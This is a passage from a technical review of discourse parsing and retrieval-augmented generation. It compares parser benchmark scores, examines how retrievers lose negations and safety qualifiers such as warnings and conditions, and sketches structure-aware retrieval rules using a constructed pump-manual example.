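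Morey, Muller and Asher (2017), in *How much progress have we made on RST discourse parsing?*, rescored nine parsers and showed how much the scoring procedure affects the results. A 2014 parser by Feng and Hirst scored 84.3 for spans under RST-Parseval and 68.6 under the strict procedure. Its full score fell from 56.2 to 44.6. Morey and colleagues also found that some researchers had pooled the spans from all articles before computing F1, while others had averaged the F1 scores of individual articles, which gave higher numbers. When every parser was scored the same way, newer neural methods had closed at most 16% of the remaining gap to human agreement on fully labeled trees, whereas published figures had suggested a 51% reduction on relations.

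The human figures come from 53 Treebank articles that two people annotated separately. Under the strict procedure, their trees agreed at 78.7 for spans, 66.8 for nuclearity, 57.1 for relations and 55.0 for all three together. So for almost half of the spans, trained annotators differed on the boundaries, the nucleus or the relation.

### Results on newspaper articles

The usual benchmark is the Treebank's 38 test articles. In the table below, the fine-tuned Llama 2 is Maekawa and colleagues' parser. Gessler and Zeldes tested Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and DMRST, a specialized parser that uses an encoder, which is a language model that represents text but does not write it. Liu and colleagues tested the Disco-RAG parser, a Llama-3.3-70B model prompted without examples. *RAG-RST* (Sediqin and Argamon, 2026) introduced the system of the same name in October. The sequence-labeling parser comes from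 *Top-down Discourse Parsing via Sequence Labelling* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021).

| Parser | Scoring | Span | Nuclearity | Relation | Full |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | Strict | 79.8 | 70.4 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| DMRST with a 1B encoder, fine-tuned | Strict | 79.5 | 69.1 | 58.1 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | Strict | 77.8 | 68.3 | 58.5 | 57.2 |
| Disco-RAG's parser, prompted | Strict | 70.4 | 63.1 | 58.6 | – |
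| Qwen 3.5 397B, prompted | Strict | 60.9 | 39.3 | 33.6 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | Strict | 41.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 | 25.2 |
| Human agreement | Strict | 78.7 | 66.8 | 57.1 | 55.0 |
| RAG-RST | RST-Parseval | 89.2 | 79.1 | 71.1 | 67.4 |
| Sequence-labeling parser | RST-Parseval | 86.4 | 73.4 | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| Human agreement | RST-Parseval | 88.3 | 77.3 | 65.4 | 64.7 |

The fine-tuned Llama 2 scores slightly above human agreement on all four measures. This doesn't mean it reads better than a person, because a fine-tuned parser learns the habits of the people who annotated the Treebank, and reproducing those habits raises its score. The human figures also come mostly from articles outside the test set.

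Large models do much worse when they rely on prompting alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but its full score is less than half that of DMRST, which has 1 billion. This is partly because DeepSeek's output was malformed for 9 of the 38 articles, each of which scored zero. But even if it had done as well on those nine as on the rest, its full score would have been only around 30. Qwen reached only 28.1, even though Gessler and Zeldes let it reason at length first and forced it to produce valid trees. They left out closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, so that others could reproduce the results. The newest of those models could do better. General models also trail specialized parsers on conversations with several speakers. In the tests for *DraDDP* (2026), the best text-only general model scored 42.18 for finding a link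 and its relation together.

The Disco-RAG parser is therefore an outlier. Its relation score is within 1.4 points of the fine-tuned Llama 2's and 25 points above that of Qwen, a newer and larger model that was given examples. It also labels an unusually high share of the spans it finds with the right relation, 83% (58.6/70.4), compared with 75% for the fine-tuned Llama 2 and 73% for human annotators. The scoring method may be the cause, since a strict span score of 40.8, which would be close to DeepSeek's result, would become 70.4 under RST-Parseval. This is only a guess, because Liu and colleagues say they followed Maekawa and colleagues' procedure and used the benchmark's official scripts. Still, the 58.6 figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

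Disco-RAG, however, parses chunks of 256 tokens rather than whole articles, and short texts are easier to parse. Liu and colleagues also asked three people to judge the output for ten test questions from each of their three datasets. On average, the judges accepted 72% of the trees within chunks and 80% of the graphs linking different chunks. The instructions allowed them to accept a structure that captured the major relations but had errors of detail, so a tree with one misplaced condition could pass.

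### Supplying the annotation convention with examples

Sediqin and Argamon argue that prompted models do badly because they were trained on many explanations and contrasts in ordinary text but haven't learned the *annotation convention*, the rules annotators use to decide, for instance, where Elaboration ends and Background begins. RAG-RST supplies the convention through examples, without changing the model's parameters.

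The system uses retrieval to parse. It first stores pairs of units from GUM, a corpus of written and spoken English in many genres, with the human labels for each pair. For a new pair, an embedding model produces vectors *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, and the system joins *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and |*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>| into one vector. It then retrieves up to 50 similar pairs and puts the labeled ones in a prompt. LLaMA-3, a model with 8 billion parameters, uses the prompt to predict the nucleus and relation for the new pair.

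The simpler version labels all neighboring pairs before building the tree, while the dynamic version retrieves examples each time the parser joins two pieces (a "reduce" step). If one of the pieces is already a larger span, its vector is the average of its units' vectors, so earlier decisions influence which examples the model receives. The dynamic version raised the full score from 66.3 to 67.4 and the relation score from 69.4 to 71.1. An existing classifier still chooses between shift and reduce.

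Without examples, LLaMA-3 scored 79.4 for nuclearity and 73.8 for relations on development articles. With examples from GUM, it scored 82.9 and 76.8. Adding unlabeled pairs of newspaper sentences to the index raised the scores to 84.6 and 78.8. These pairs never appear in the prompt, so they can only have changed which labeled examples the model received, or how many. The relation score also varied with the number of examples. It was 72.8 with 20, slightly lower than with none, then peaked at 50 and fell to 77.1 at 70. Sediqin and Argamon take the peak as a sign that examples demonstrate the convention, because more evidence about the pair itself should not lower the score. The result at 20 fits this account poorly, since even a few demonstrations should help a model that lacks the convention.

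If the explanation is right, some of the errors in the table are harmless. A cautious system would treat Elaboration and Background alike, so confusing them has little effect. Labeling a condition as Elaboration would be more serious.

RAG-RST's lead over other parsers is smaller than reported. Sediqin and Argamon say they took the baseline scores from published papers and that every score in their comparison uses RST-Parseval. But their figures for Feng and Hirst's parser (68.6, 55.9, 45.8 and 44.6) exactly match the scores Morey and colleagues give under a stricter measure. They also list Koto and colleagues' sequence-labeling parser at 50.3 on the "full" score, 17.1 points below RAG-RST. Koto and colleagues reported 60.3 under RST-Parseval, which reduces the lead to 7.1 points.

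The same mismatch affects the comparison with Maekawa and colleagues. Their strict span score of 79.8 converts to 89.9 under RST-Parseval, slightly above RAG-RST's 89.2. However, they started from the reference units, which is easier than starting from units that a program found, as RAG-RST does. The published scores are not enough to tell which parser is better. The fairest baseline is probably Sediqin and Argamon's own earlier parser, which seems to use the same scale. RAG-RST improves on it by 7.0 points for relations and 4.0 on the full score.

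### Unmarked relations, long spans and unfamiliar texts

A discourse marker makes a relation much easier to find. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the GUM corpus. In "I bought it because it was funny", the word "because" signals the cause. In "I'm so not hungry right now, it's hard for me to think about food", the reader has to infer it. The parser in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025), which handled only relations between adjacent sentences, identified 89.6% of marked relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank and 67.8% of unmarked ones.

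One task in the DISRPT 2025 competition was to choose the right relation for pairs of text spans in 38 corpora and 16 languages. Ju and colleagues' system averaged 71.28% accuracy with a shared set of 17 relations. That is very close to RAG-RST's relation score, but the DISRPT task is easier in one important way, because the competition supplied both spans and the direction of the relation. The system didn't have to discover, for example, that a warning in one paragraph applied to a step in another.

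Finding that link gets harder as spans grow. In Gessler and Zeldes's tests on the Treebank, every parser found 91 to 94% of the spans made of two units. For spans of 9 to 16 units, DMRST with the 1-billion-parameter encoder found 58.7%, and the models with about 30 billion parameters found 50.5 to 53.8%. On GUM, when DMRST also had to identify the nucleus and relation, it recovered fewer than one in five spans of 17 to 32 units. A closing paragraph that rejects a whole page of claims is a long span, and it is often a more important qualifier than a condition in the same sentence as its advice, which is usually a short span.

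Medical pages and manuals also differ from the newspaper articles on which many parsers train. Maekawa and colleagues measured the effect by training on one corpus and testing on another:

| Training text | Test text | Span | Nuclearity | Relation | Full |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Newspaper articles | Newspaper articles | 79.8 | 70.4 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| GUM | GUM | 76.4 | 64.7 | 56.4 | 55.2 |
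| Newspaper articles | GUM | 72.6 | 55.6 | 43.0 | 40.5 |
| GUM | Newspaper articles | 79.7 | 66.5 | 53.2 | 51.1 |
| Home-repair manuals | Home-repair manuals | 79.1 | 60.4 | 55.1 | 47.3 |

When the parser was trained on newspapers and tested on GUM, its relation score fell by 17 points and its span score by only 7. When it was trained on GUM and tested on newspapers, its span score was almost the same as that of a parser trained on newspapers. So the parser can often group text correctly in a new genre, but it labels the relations less reliably. Different annotation conventions in the two corpora probably account for some of the loss, which fits Sediqin and Argamon's explanation. Training on several genres also seems to transfer better than training on one.

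Of these texts, the repair manuals are closest to safety instructions. Even when trained on other manuals, the parser identified the nucleus correctly for only 60.4% of spans, 10 percentage points lower than on newspapers. A system that relied on this parser to keep nuclei and drop satellites would often keep the wrong part.

Parsers have less training data and lower scores for languages other than English. Gessler and Zeldes's best full scores, when the parser was given the units, ranged from 23.1 for German to 44.9 for Chinese. Annotators of the German data left headlines unattached to the rest of the text, so Gessler and Zeldes followed DISRPT and removed them. The data therefore has no examples of a heading that governs the text below it. The English Treebank has no section headings either, so a parser trained on these corpora has little chance to learn a link like the one between "Do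 not" and the seizure list.

### Answers that depend on two relations

Many safe answers need more than one relation. An accurate answer about the tablet needs both the contrast, which shows that the writer rejects the websites' claim, and the condition, which limits the danger to people with ulcers. If a parser recovers each relation independently with probability *p*, it recovers both with probability *p*². Using the relation scores as *p*, this gives about 51% for RAG-RST (0.711²) and about 34% for Disco-RAG's parser (0.586²). For three relations, the figures are 36% and 20%. The newspaper-trained Llama 2 scored 43.0 for relations on GUM, which would give 18% for two relations.

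These estimates are rough because errors are not independent. In the tablet example, one early reduce spoiled both the condition and the contrast. Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*, found that their dialogue parsers relied mainly on the relations earlier in a conversation and much less on what the speakers said, so one wrong label could lead to others. If errors always occurred together, both relations would be right as often as either one, which is 71% of the time for RAG-RST. If errors overlapped as little as possible, both would be right 2*p* − 1 of the time, or 42%. For Disco-RAG's parser, the range is 17% to 59%.

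F1 also differs from the probability of recovering a relation that an answer needs. That probability depends on recall, whereas F1 combines missed relations with false ones. F1 equals recall when the predicted and reference trees have the same number of spans, but it is still an average over easy and hard relations. RAG-RST's 0.711 also comes from the lenient procedure, so part of its advantage over 0.586 may reflect the scoring. A wrong relation does not always produce a wrong answer, because the generator can often infer the connection from the original text. Liu and colleagues found that Disco-RAG still beat ordinary RAG when they deliberately damaged its trees.

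### Rare relations in an average

A parser can have a high average score and still fail completely on the relations that matter for safety. Tomisaki and colleagues tested two parsers on conversations between pairs of people building structures in the game *Minecraft*. The corpus was labelled with SDRT relations and translated from English into Japanese. One parser was a fine-tuned Llama-3 model, and the other was GPT-5.5, prompted with zero, one or four example conversations.

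| Relation | Number in test | Llama-3, fine-tuned | GPT-5.5, no examples | GPT-5.5, four examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conditional | 13 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Contrast | 68 | 76 | 55 | 73 |
| Correction | 403 | 75 | 22 | 60 |
| Weighted average, all relations | 5,824 | 79 | 41 | 72 |

The fine-tuned parser had the highest average score but identified no conditions correctly. The average weights each type of relation by how often it occurs, and only 13 of the 5,824 relations were conditions, so a perfect score on them would have raised the average by about 0.2 points. Giving GPT-5.5 four examples raised its average by 31 points but lowered its score on conditions from 22 to 0, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose the version that missed every condition.

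The Treebank benchmark has the same weakness. Morey and colleagues note that separate scores for each relation, or an average that weights every relation equally, would show how parsers do on infrequent ones. Maekawa and colleagues plot a score for each class of relation, and their parser beats an earlier one on most classes, including less frequent ones. Attribution and Condition have their own classes, but the benchmark puts Contrast, Concession and Antithesis in one class, so a parser could get a perfect score without distinguishing a claim the writer rejects from a point the writer concedes. Warnings have no class at all, so the scores don't measure whether a parser finds them.

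Gessler and Zeldes found that the parsers whose errors they examined predicted common relations too often, especially Elaboration. This lowers their average accuracy only slightly, since Elaboration is usually a good guess, but each wrong guess could make a system miss a qualifier.

Even separate scores mean little when a test contains so few examples. A second corpus, of chat from the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, contained 12 conditions. The fine-tuned English parser scored 53 on them, and two Japanese parsers scored 78 and 63. A few sentences could account for the whole difference. The zero on *Minecraft* is also less certain than it looks, because a parser that found one condition in five would still miss all 13 about 5% of the time. A test could need nearly 400 conditions to estimate recall on them to within five percentage points.

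## Using discourse structure to decide what is retrieved

With a discourse tree, a retriever could look for the text that limits a passage as well as the passage itself. Similarity search is bad at finding this limiting text. Some existing retrievers use discourse trees, and others use a document's headings. In tests, both kinds led to somewhat better answers than ordinary retrieval, but neither searches specifically for limiting text.

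### Why similarity search leaves qualifiers behind

When a chunk boundary separates a warning from the text it governs, the warning is retrieved only if it matches the question on its own. If someone asks how to release the pressure in a pump, a step about releasing pressure will match well, but "This does not apply to models with a red label" shares almost no words with the question, even though it may be the most important sentence on the page. Smaller chunks make the problem worse because more qualifiers end up in chunks of their own.

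Even when a negation is inside the chunk, the embedding may barely reflect it. *NevIR* (2023) tests retrievers on pairs of nearly identical passages that differ in a negation, with one question for each passage. A retriever gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage higher for both questions, so random ranking scores 25%. A retriever that ignores the negation ranks the same passage first both times and scores zero. In 2023, most types of retriever scored below 25%.

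Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. These are some of their results:

| Model | How it compares question and passage | Pairs right |
|---|---|---:|
| TF-IDF | Matches words | 2.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Embeds each separately | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Embeds each separately | 39.0% |
| Jina reranker v2 | Reads both together | 65.2% |
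| o3-mini, prompted to rank | Reads both together | 77.3% |

Models that read the question and passage together do much better, but they have to process every passage again for each new question. Search systems therefore use them as *rerankers*, which reorder a short list found by a faster method. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement. A mixture of embedding and keyword search ranked the right passage higher for 52.3% of single questions but got only 10.8% of pairs right, so it usually favored the same passage whichever question it received. When the language model Qwen3-14B reranked the top 20 results, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose to 59.0%. Bian and colleagues also trained a small ranker only on the paired passages. It chose correctly for 56.6% of questions, slightly more than the original search, but the right passage's average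 rank fell from 4 to 92. Both passages of a pair reached the top ten for only 64 of the 2,736 questions, compared with 2,547 for the original search.

Newer embedding models still respond weakly to negation. For *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026), Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues had a language model edit documents to support the opposite of an original claim, producing 63,372 pairs. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3's embedding model scored the original higher in 58.1% of pairs and Jina's in 56.3%, and the two scores typically differed by 0.01 or less. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, scored the original higher in 83.9%. Its score changes when an edit removes words that match the query, but the formula can't tell which version answers a question, so this result doesn't mean that BM25 handles negation correctly. TF-IDF, which also matches words, got almost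 every NevIR pair wrong.

Safety instructions use sentence negation (such as "not"), negative prefixes (as in "unsafe") and implicit negation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) found that models did better on NevIR pairs with sentence negation than on pairs with either of the other two forms.

Users can't reliably avoid the problem by wording their questions carefully. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests retrievers on 3,452 questions that exclude something, such as a request for science fiction films other than a named one. BM25 ranked the wanted document above the excluded one 53.5% of the time, and the best retriever in the main comparison did so 68.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. Training on negation has helped only narrowly so far. Of the four kinds of model that van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned, only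 one, a reranker, improved on ExcluIR after training on NevIR or the reverse. An embedding model reached 50.1% on NevIR after training but became nearly useless for ordinary search, scoring 0.06 out of 1. A stopping point chosen to balance the two tasks gave 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on ordinary search.

Refutations in other documents are also hard to find by similarity. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built a system to find medical research that contradicts a given claim. They measured its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/*r* where *r* is the position of the first correct result. An elaborate version based on embeddings scored 0.023, about what a system would get if the first contradiction were always in 43rd place. A simpler version scored 0.750. It used BM25, kept only sentences that matched one of 23 negation patterns, and passed them to a model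 that checks for contradictions. The two versions differ in several ways, so embeddings may not account for the whole gap. The pattern filter would also discard a refutation such as "this is dangerous", which matches none of the patterns.

### Searching a discourse tree

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Chunking*, built a retriever for long documents around RST. It works in five steps:

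1. A parser builds a discourse tree for each paragraph, using whole sentences as the smallest units. To train it, Chen and colleagues merged the clauses of each sentence in the RST Discourse Treebank and kept the relations between sentences.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, works up each tree and writes a summary for every pair of spans that it joins. If the spans are short, the program may just join their text.
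3. The parser treats the paragraph summaries as units and builds a tree for the whole document. The program then puts the paragraph trees back in place of their summaries.
4. An embedding model produces a vector for every sentence and every summary.
5. The retriever ranks all of these by similarity to the question. If a sentence comes up, the retriever takes it. If a summary comes up, it takes the five most similar unused sentences beneath it. It stops when it has enough text.

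Using whole sentences is safer because a condition in the same sentence as the advice, as in "Take the tablet if you have no ulcer", can't be lost, however poor the parser is. But a warning in the next sentence can still be lost. The retriever takes a sentence without checking what the tree connects to it, and the selection step doesn't use relation labels. The warning is retrieved only if it resembles the question, or if it is among the five best matches under a summary that resembles the question. The document-level parser also works from summaries, so if Llama leaves a warning out of a paragraph's summary, the parser can't link that warning to other paragraphs.

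Chen and colleagues tested the retriever mainly on QASPER, which has questions about research papers, and QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about stories and articles. One baseline, RAPTOR, groups passages by similarity and summarizes each group. Another, Bisection, is the most informative because it differs from the full system only in replacing the discourse tree with one that repeatedly splits the text in half. The results below use 400 words of retrieved text, OpenAI embeddings and answers by GPT-4.1-mini.

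| Retriever | QASPER evidence found | QASPER answers (F1) | QuALITY answers (accuracy) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chunks of up to 100 words | 73.4 | 44.8 | 71.1 |
| Single sentences | 72.4 | 45.8 | 69.9 |
| RAPTOR | 70.0 | 43.9 | 70.7 |
| Bisection | 74.2 | 45.7 | 72.0 |
| Discourse tree | 76.0 | 46.3 | 73.5 |

The discourse tree beat Bisection by 0.01 to 2.06 points in all 36 comparisons, which covered three generators, two embedding models, three text lengths and these two datasets. The benefit of discourse structure therefore seems real but small. The single-sentence baseline scored 0.09 points higher than the tree in one QASPER setting. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, the tree led RAPTOR by only 0.07 points on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with reference answers.

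None of these scores counts lost warnings or harmful answers. The evidence score for QASPER comes closest, because it measures what share of the words marked as evidence the retriever found. But it gives equal weight to a condition and a background detail of the same length. Even the best result in the table missed about a quarter of the evidence, and the score doesn't show whether that quarter contained qualifiers.

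*DiscoRAG* (Chernyavskiy, Ostyakova and Ilvovsky, 2026) uses the relations more directly, in an agent that summarizes long documents in response to a question. (Disco-RAG, the similarly named system by Liu and colleagues, gives discourse structure to the generator.) A classifier first judges the question's complexity and selects a retrieval strategy. For questions that depend on the structure of the whole text, the agent moves through an RST tree and uses the relations to collect evidence from distant but related passages. An agent that follows relations could in principle go from an instruction to its exception, even if the two share few words.

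Chernyavskiy and colleagues tested DiscoRAG on SQuALITY, a collection of stories with questions and summaries, to which they added questions that require reasoning about the whole narrative. They report that it did considerably better than both standard RAG and RAG with a longer context, which supports using discourse relations to connect scattered evidence. But stories seldom tell readers how to do something dangerous, so these results are weak evidence that the agent would find the exception to an instruction.

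### Following the document's headings

Another approach uses the document's existing layout structure. *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes Retrieve-DocumentRoute-Read, a system that represents each document as a tree of headings with passages beneath them. The system needs no discourse parser, and the researchers built trees for 5.8 million Wikipedia pages in about 20 minutes.

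The system first retrieves the five passages most similar to the question. For each source page, a language model called the router receives all the headings, the retrieved passages and the other passages under the same headings. It can select a passage for the answer, open another heading to get the text below it, or stop. After a few rounds, the selected passages go to the generator. The router can therefore reach a section called "Exceptions" even if nothing in that section resembles the question.

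On the University of Utah page, the router would receive the words "Do not" if the page marked them up as a heading. It would then have the link between "Do not" and the four dangerous actions, which is the hardest link to represent in RST. But as Xu, Feng and colleagues define the method, the router selects only passages, and the generator receives only those passages. The router could use "Do not" to find the right part of the page and then pass on the four actions without it. Including the headings above each selected passage would fix this and add only a few words.

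Xu, Feng and colleagues tested the system on five sets of questions about facts in Wikipedia. One set, ASQA, contains ambiguous questions that each have several correct short answers. The table shows the share of those answers that appeared in the retrieved text and in the final response.

| Version | In retrieved text | In response | Words retrieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 57.3% | 45.3% | 104 |
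| No router | 51.7% | 40.9% | 100 |
| Router without headings | 49.8% | 41.3% | 68 |
| Router can't open headings | 52.9% | 42.5% | 82 |
| Router can't stop | 61.2% | 42.9% | 176 |

The headings account for most of the improvement in responses, since a router without them does little better than no router. In the last row, forcing the router to keep going retrieved more of the correct answers but made the responses worse, probably because it also retrieved irrelevant text. This matters for any method that fetches extra context. As in Chen and colleagues' tests, the scores measure correct answers, so a response could score well while leaving out every caution on the page.

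### A rule for fetching qualifiers

To be safe, a retriever would need to fetch every span that qualifies the one it has found, including spans that qualify the larger section that contains it. The rule below is an illustration, not a published method.

```
for each retrieved span s:
    add s to the result
    v = s
    while v has a parent:
        for each sibling u of v:
            if a qualifying relation joins u and v:
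                add u to the result
        v = parent of v
return the result in document order
```

The qualifying relations are Condition, Contrast, Concession, Antithesis, Evaluation and Attribution, plus the link between a heading and its text. The rule applies regardless of nuclearity because either side of a relation may contain the correction. It also adds the whole of *u*, so any qualifiers inside *u* are included.

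Here is a constructed passage from a pump manual:

1. The pump must be off for thirty minutes before you start.
2. Loosen the filter cap half a turn to release the pressure.
3. Wait until the pressure gauge reads zero.
4. Unscrew the cap and lift out the filter.
5. Never loosen the cap on a pump with a red label.
6. These pumps hold their pressure even when they are off.

A technician asks, "How do I release the pressure in the filter housing?" and the retriever selects the two best-matching sentences. In the correct tree, the prohibition applies to the whole procedure, but in the other tree the parser has attached it only to sentence 4, the nearest step that also mentions the cap.

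```
Correct tree
1–6  Contrast
├── 1–4  Condition
│   ├── 1
│   └── 2–4  Sequence: 2, 3, 4
└── 5–6  Explanation: 5, 6

Tree with one wrong attachment
1–6  Condition
├── 1
└── 2–6  Sequence
    ├── 2
    ├── 3
    └── 4–6  Contrast
        ├── 4
        └── 5–6  Explanation: 5, 6
```

With invented similarity scores, the results are:

| Sentence | Score | Similarity only | Rule, correct tree | Rule, wrong tree |
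|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 1. Off for thirty minutes | 0.43 | – | Fetched | Fetched |
| 2. Loosen the cap | 0.86 | Fetched | Fetched | Fetched |
| 3. Wait for zero | 0.74 | Fetched | Fetched | Fetched |
| 4. Unscrew the cap | 0.58 | – | – | – |
| 5. Never with a red label | 0.49 | – | Fetched | – |
| 6. These pumps hold pressure | 0.61 | – | Fetched | – |

Similarity search alone retrieves the dangerous step but neither the prohibition nor the condition that limits it. Retrieving a third sentence would add "These pumps hold their pressure even when they are off", with no indication of which pumps. The retriever would need to return five of the six sentences to include the prohibition and all six to include the condition.

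With the correct tree, the rule starts at sentence 2. Its siblings are the other steps, which are linked by Sequence. Sequence isn't a qualifying relation, so the rule adds nothing. One level up, a Condition relation joins the steps to sentence 1, so the rule adds that sentence. At the next level, a Contrast relation joins sentences 1–4 to the prohibition and its explanation, so the rule adds both.

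In the wrong tree, the prohibition is inside a sibling of sentence 2 that the parser has labeled as just another step, so the rule skips it. The rule still retrieves the thirty-minute condition, which could make the answer more misleading. A technician with a red-label pump might wait thirty minutes and assume the housing is safe to open, although these pumps stay under pressure when they are off. Every relation label in the wrong tree is reasonable, and only the scope of the prohibition has changed.

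A wrong label would be just as harmful. If the parser had attached the prohibition correctly but labeled it Elaboration, which parsers already predict too often, the rule would also have skipped it. Adding Elaboration to the list of qualifying relations would prevent that error but also retrieve a lot of ordinary detail. In any tree, every other sentence is inside a sibling of the retrieved span or of one of the spans above it, so if all relations qualified, the rule would return the whole document.

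A more cautious version could also fetch every sentence in the same section that contains words such as "never", "only" or "unless", regardless of where the parser attached it. In the pump example, this would recover sentence 5 even though the parser built the wrong tree. In a section with many warnings, it may be simpler to give the generator the whole section, or to use contextual retrieval or late chunking, which include surrounding context when they index each chunk.

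### Similar rules for regulations and manuals

Legal and technical rules often put an exception far from the provision it limits. *BifrostRAG* (2025) lists exceptions and conditions among the four main ways US construction safety rules relate to each other. *GraphCompliance* (2025) objects that similarity search can return a provision without the exception or definition that governs it, and the same objection applies to warnings.

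Some retrievers for regulations already follow links much as the illustrative rule does. RefWalk, the system in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026), follows links between Korean legal provisions and can retrieve exceptions. The system in *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026), which is for a United Nations vehicle regulation, adds the paragraphs a chunk refers to, then the paragraphs those refer to, and so on.

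These systems have an advantage over discourse parsing because a printed reference such as "subject to paragraph 5.2" makes the link explicit. But many links have no such reference. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) found that 68% of the links its system missed were references without an explicit citation, such as "the provisions governing capital requirements". The prohibition in the pump manual doesn't refer to sentence 2 even vaguely, so a system that follows only citations would miss the link between them.

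Retrieving whole pages avoids some of these problems, because a caution on the same page as a procedure comes with it. Seongjun Ha (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, built a system that retrieves pages of the maintenance manual for the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. On synthetic questions about procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications, it reached 93.4% recall in the top five pages. But a caution is easier to find when someone asks about it than when they ask only about the procedure, and overall recall doesn't separate the two cases.

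### Measuring missing qualifiers

Research on drafting contracts offers a method close to the one needed. *CA-RAG* (Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan, 2026) describes a retriever that helps a language model write data-sharing agreements. Before searching, the retriever expands the query with terms for what each section must cover. It draws these terms from a formal description of such agreements and a graph of policy rules with links such as "requires" and "prohibits". For a section on transfers to third parties, for example, it also searches for transfer mechanisms and impact assessments.

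Kumar and colleagues define a *retrieval omission rate*, the share of mandatory clauses for which none of the retrieved passages gives direct support. They calculate it before generating any text, so it separates retrieval failures from generation failures. With six passages per section, their method found 59.5% of the relevant passages in their hand-labeled pool, compared with 54.0% for standard RAG. The omission rate fell for health care and stayed low for education, but in finance their method found direct support for fewer mandatory clauses than standard RAG did, even though it found more of the relevant passages overall.

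A similar rate for warnings would be the share of qualifiers governing the retrieved text that were not retrieved with it. People would first have to mark these qualifiers in the source documents, because a rate based on the parser's own tree would miss the parser's mistakes. In the pump example, the condition and the prohibition both govern the retrieved steps. Similarity search omits both, for a rate of 100%, while the rule omits neither with the correct tree (0%) and one with the wrong tree (50%). Researchers would also need to weight omissions by severity, since the qualifier left out with the wrong tree was the only sentence that could have stopped a technician from opening a red-label pump.

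## Giving the model the structure of what was retrieved

Even when a retriever fetches both an instruction and the sentence that limits it, the generator usually receives them as separate passages, without the relation between them. Disco-RAG adds these relations to the prompt, and it scored much higher than standard RAG on questions about long documents. But Liu and colleagues measured the quality of its answers, not the harm those answers might do. When they deliberately supplied wrong relations, the system did no better than with the relations left out.

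### Trees, a graph and a plan

In standard RAG, the generator looks for the most probable answer *y* given the question *q* and the set of retrieved chunks *C*. Disco-RAG gives it three more inputs: a set of trees *T*, a graph *G* and a plan *B*. With *y'* standing for any candidate answer, the two systems are:

```
Standard RAG:  y = argmax P(y' | q, C)
Disco-RAG:     y = argmax P(y' | q, C, T, G, B)
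```

The retriever is an ordinary one that returns the ten chunks most similar to the question. The new inputs come from a prompted language model in three steps:

1. **Trees.** The model parses each chunk *c* into an RST tree, and it does this for the whole collection in advance. In the formula, the probability of a tree *t* is the product of P(*e* | *c*) over its units *e*, multiplied by the product of P(*r* | *u*, *v*) over the related pairs of units *u* and *v*, where *r* is the relation.
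2. **Graph.** The model reads all the retrieved chunks together and labels every ordered pair with one of 20 relations or "unrelated". Ten chunks make 10 × 9 = 90 pairs. The probability of the graph is the product of P(*r* | *C*) over those pairs.
3. **Plan.** From the question, chunks, trees and graph, the model writes one paragraph on how to organize the answer.

The model writes all of this as text, which the generator receives along with the original chunks. The generator can therefore disregard a label that the chunks contradict, though it may also ignore labels that are correct.

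In the vitamin D example that Liu and colleagues use, one chunk reports 12% fewer cases of flu, which holds only under conditions such as deficiency and winter, and the other reports no significant effect overall. Standard RAG tends to overgeneralize, they write, and conclude that vitamin D reduces the risk of flu. Disco-RAG should conclude that it does not work broadly but may help people with a deficiency. In constructed wording, the extra input might look like this:

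```
Chunk A
├── nucleus:                Flu was 12% less common with vitamin D
└── satellite (Condition):  if adults were deficient and it was winter
Chunk B
└── nucleus:                Vitamin D had no significant effect overall
Graph
    A → B: Specifies
    B → A: Contrasts with
Plan
    Give the overall result first, then say who may benefit.
```

This only works if the retrieved text includes the condition. If the retriever returned the two results without it, the generator could report that they conflict, but not who might benefit.

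The choice of relations also limits what the system can express. The tree prompt allows 24 relations, including Condition, Concession, Antithesis and Attribution, but none for a warning, a list or a heading. The words "Do not" above the seizure list would need another label, such as Background. The graph has Contradicts and Replaces, which suit refutations and corrections in other documents, but it has no Condition. If a chunk boundary separates advice from its condition, the nearest labels are probably Specifies and Contrasts with.

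The parser's output is also weak at showing how much of the text a rule covers. The parser lists relations between pairs of single units before it draws the tree. A prohibition that governs a whole procedure, like the red-label rule in the pump manual, would appear in that list as attached to one sentence, and only the tree could show that it covers the whole procedure.

### Gains on long documents

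The main test was Loong, a benchmark of 1,600 questions, each about 10,000 to 250,000 tokens of material. The questions require a system to find a fact, compare or group items, or follow a chain of reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo graded each answer out of 100. Exact match is a stricter measure, from 0 to 1. All the systems below used Llama-3.3-70B.

| System | Score | Exact match |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard RAG | 49.33 | 0.17 |
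| Standard RAG with discourse markers | 50.41 | 0.20 |
| Standard RAG with a plan written after retrieval | 50.64 | 0.18 |
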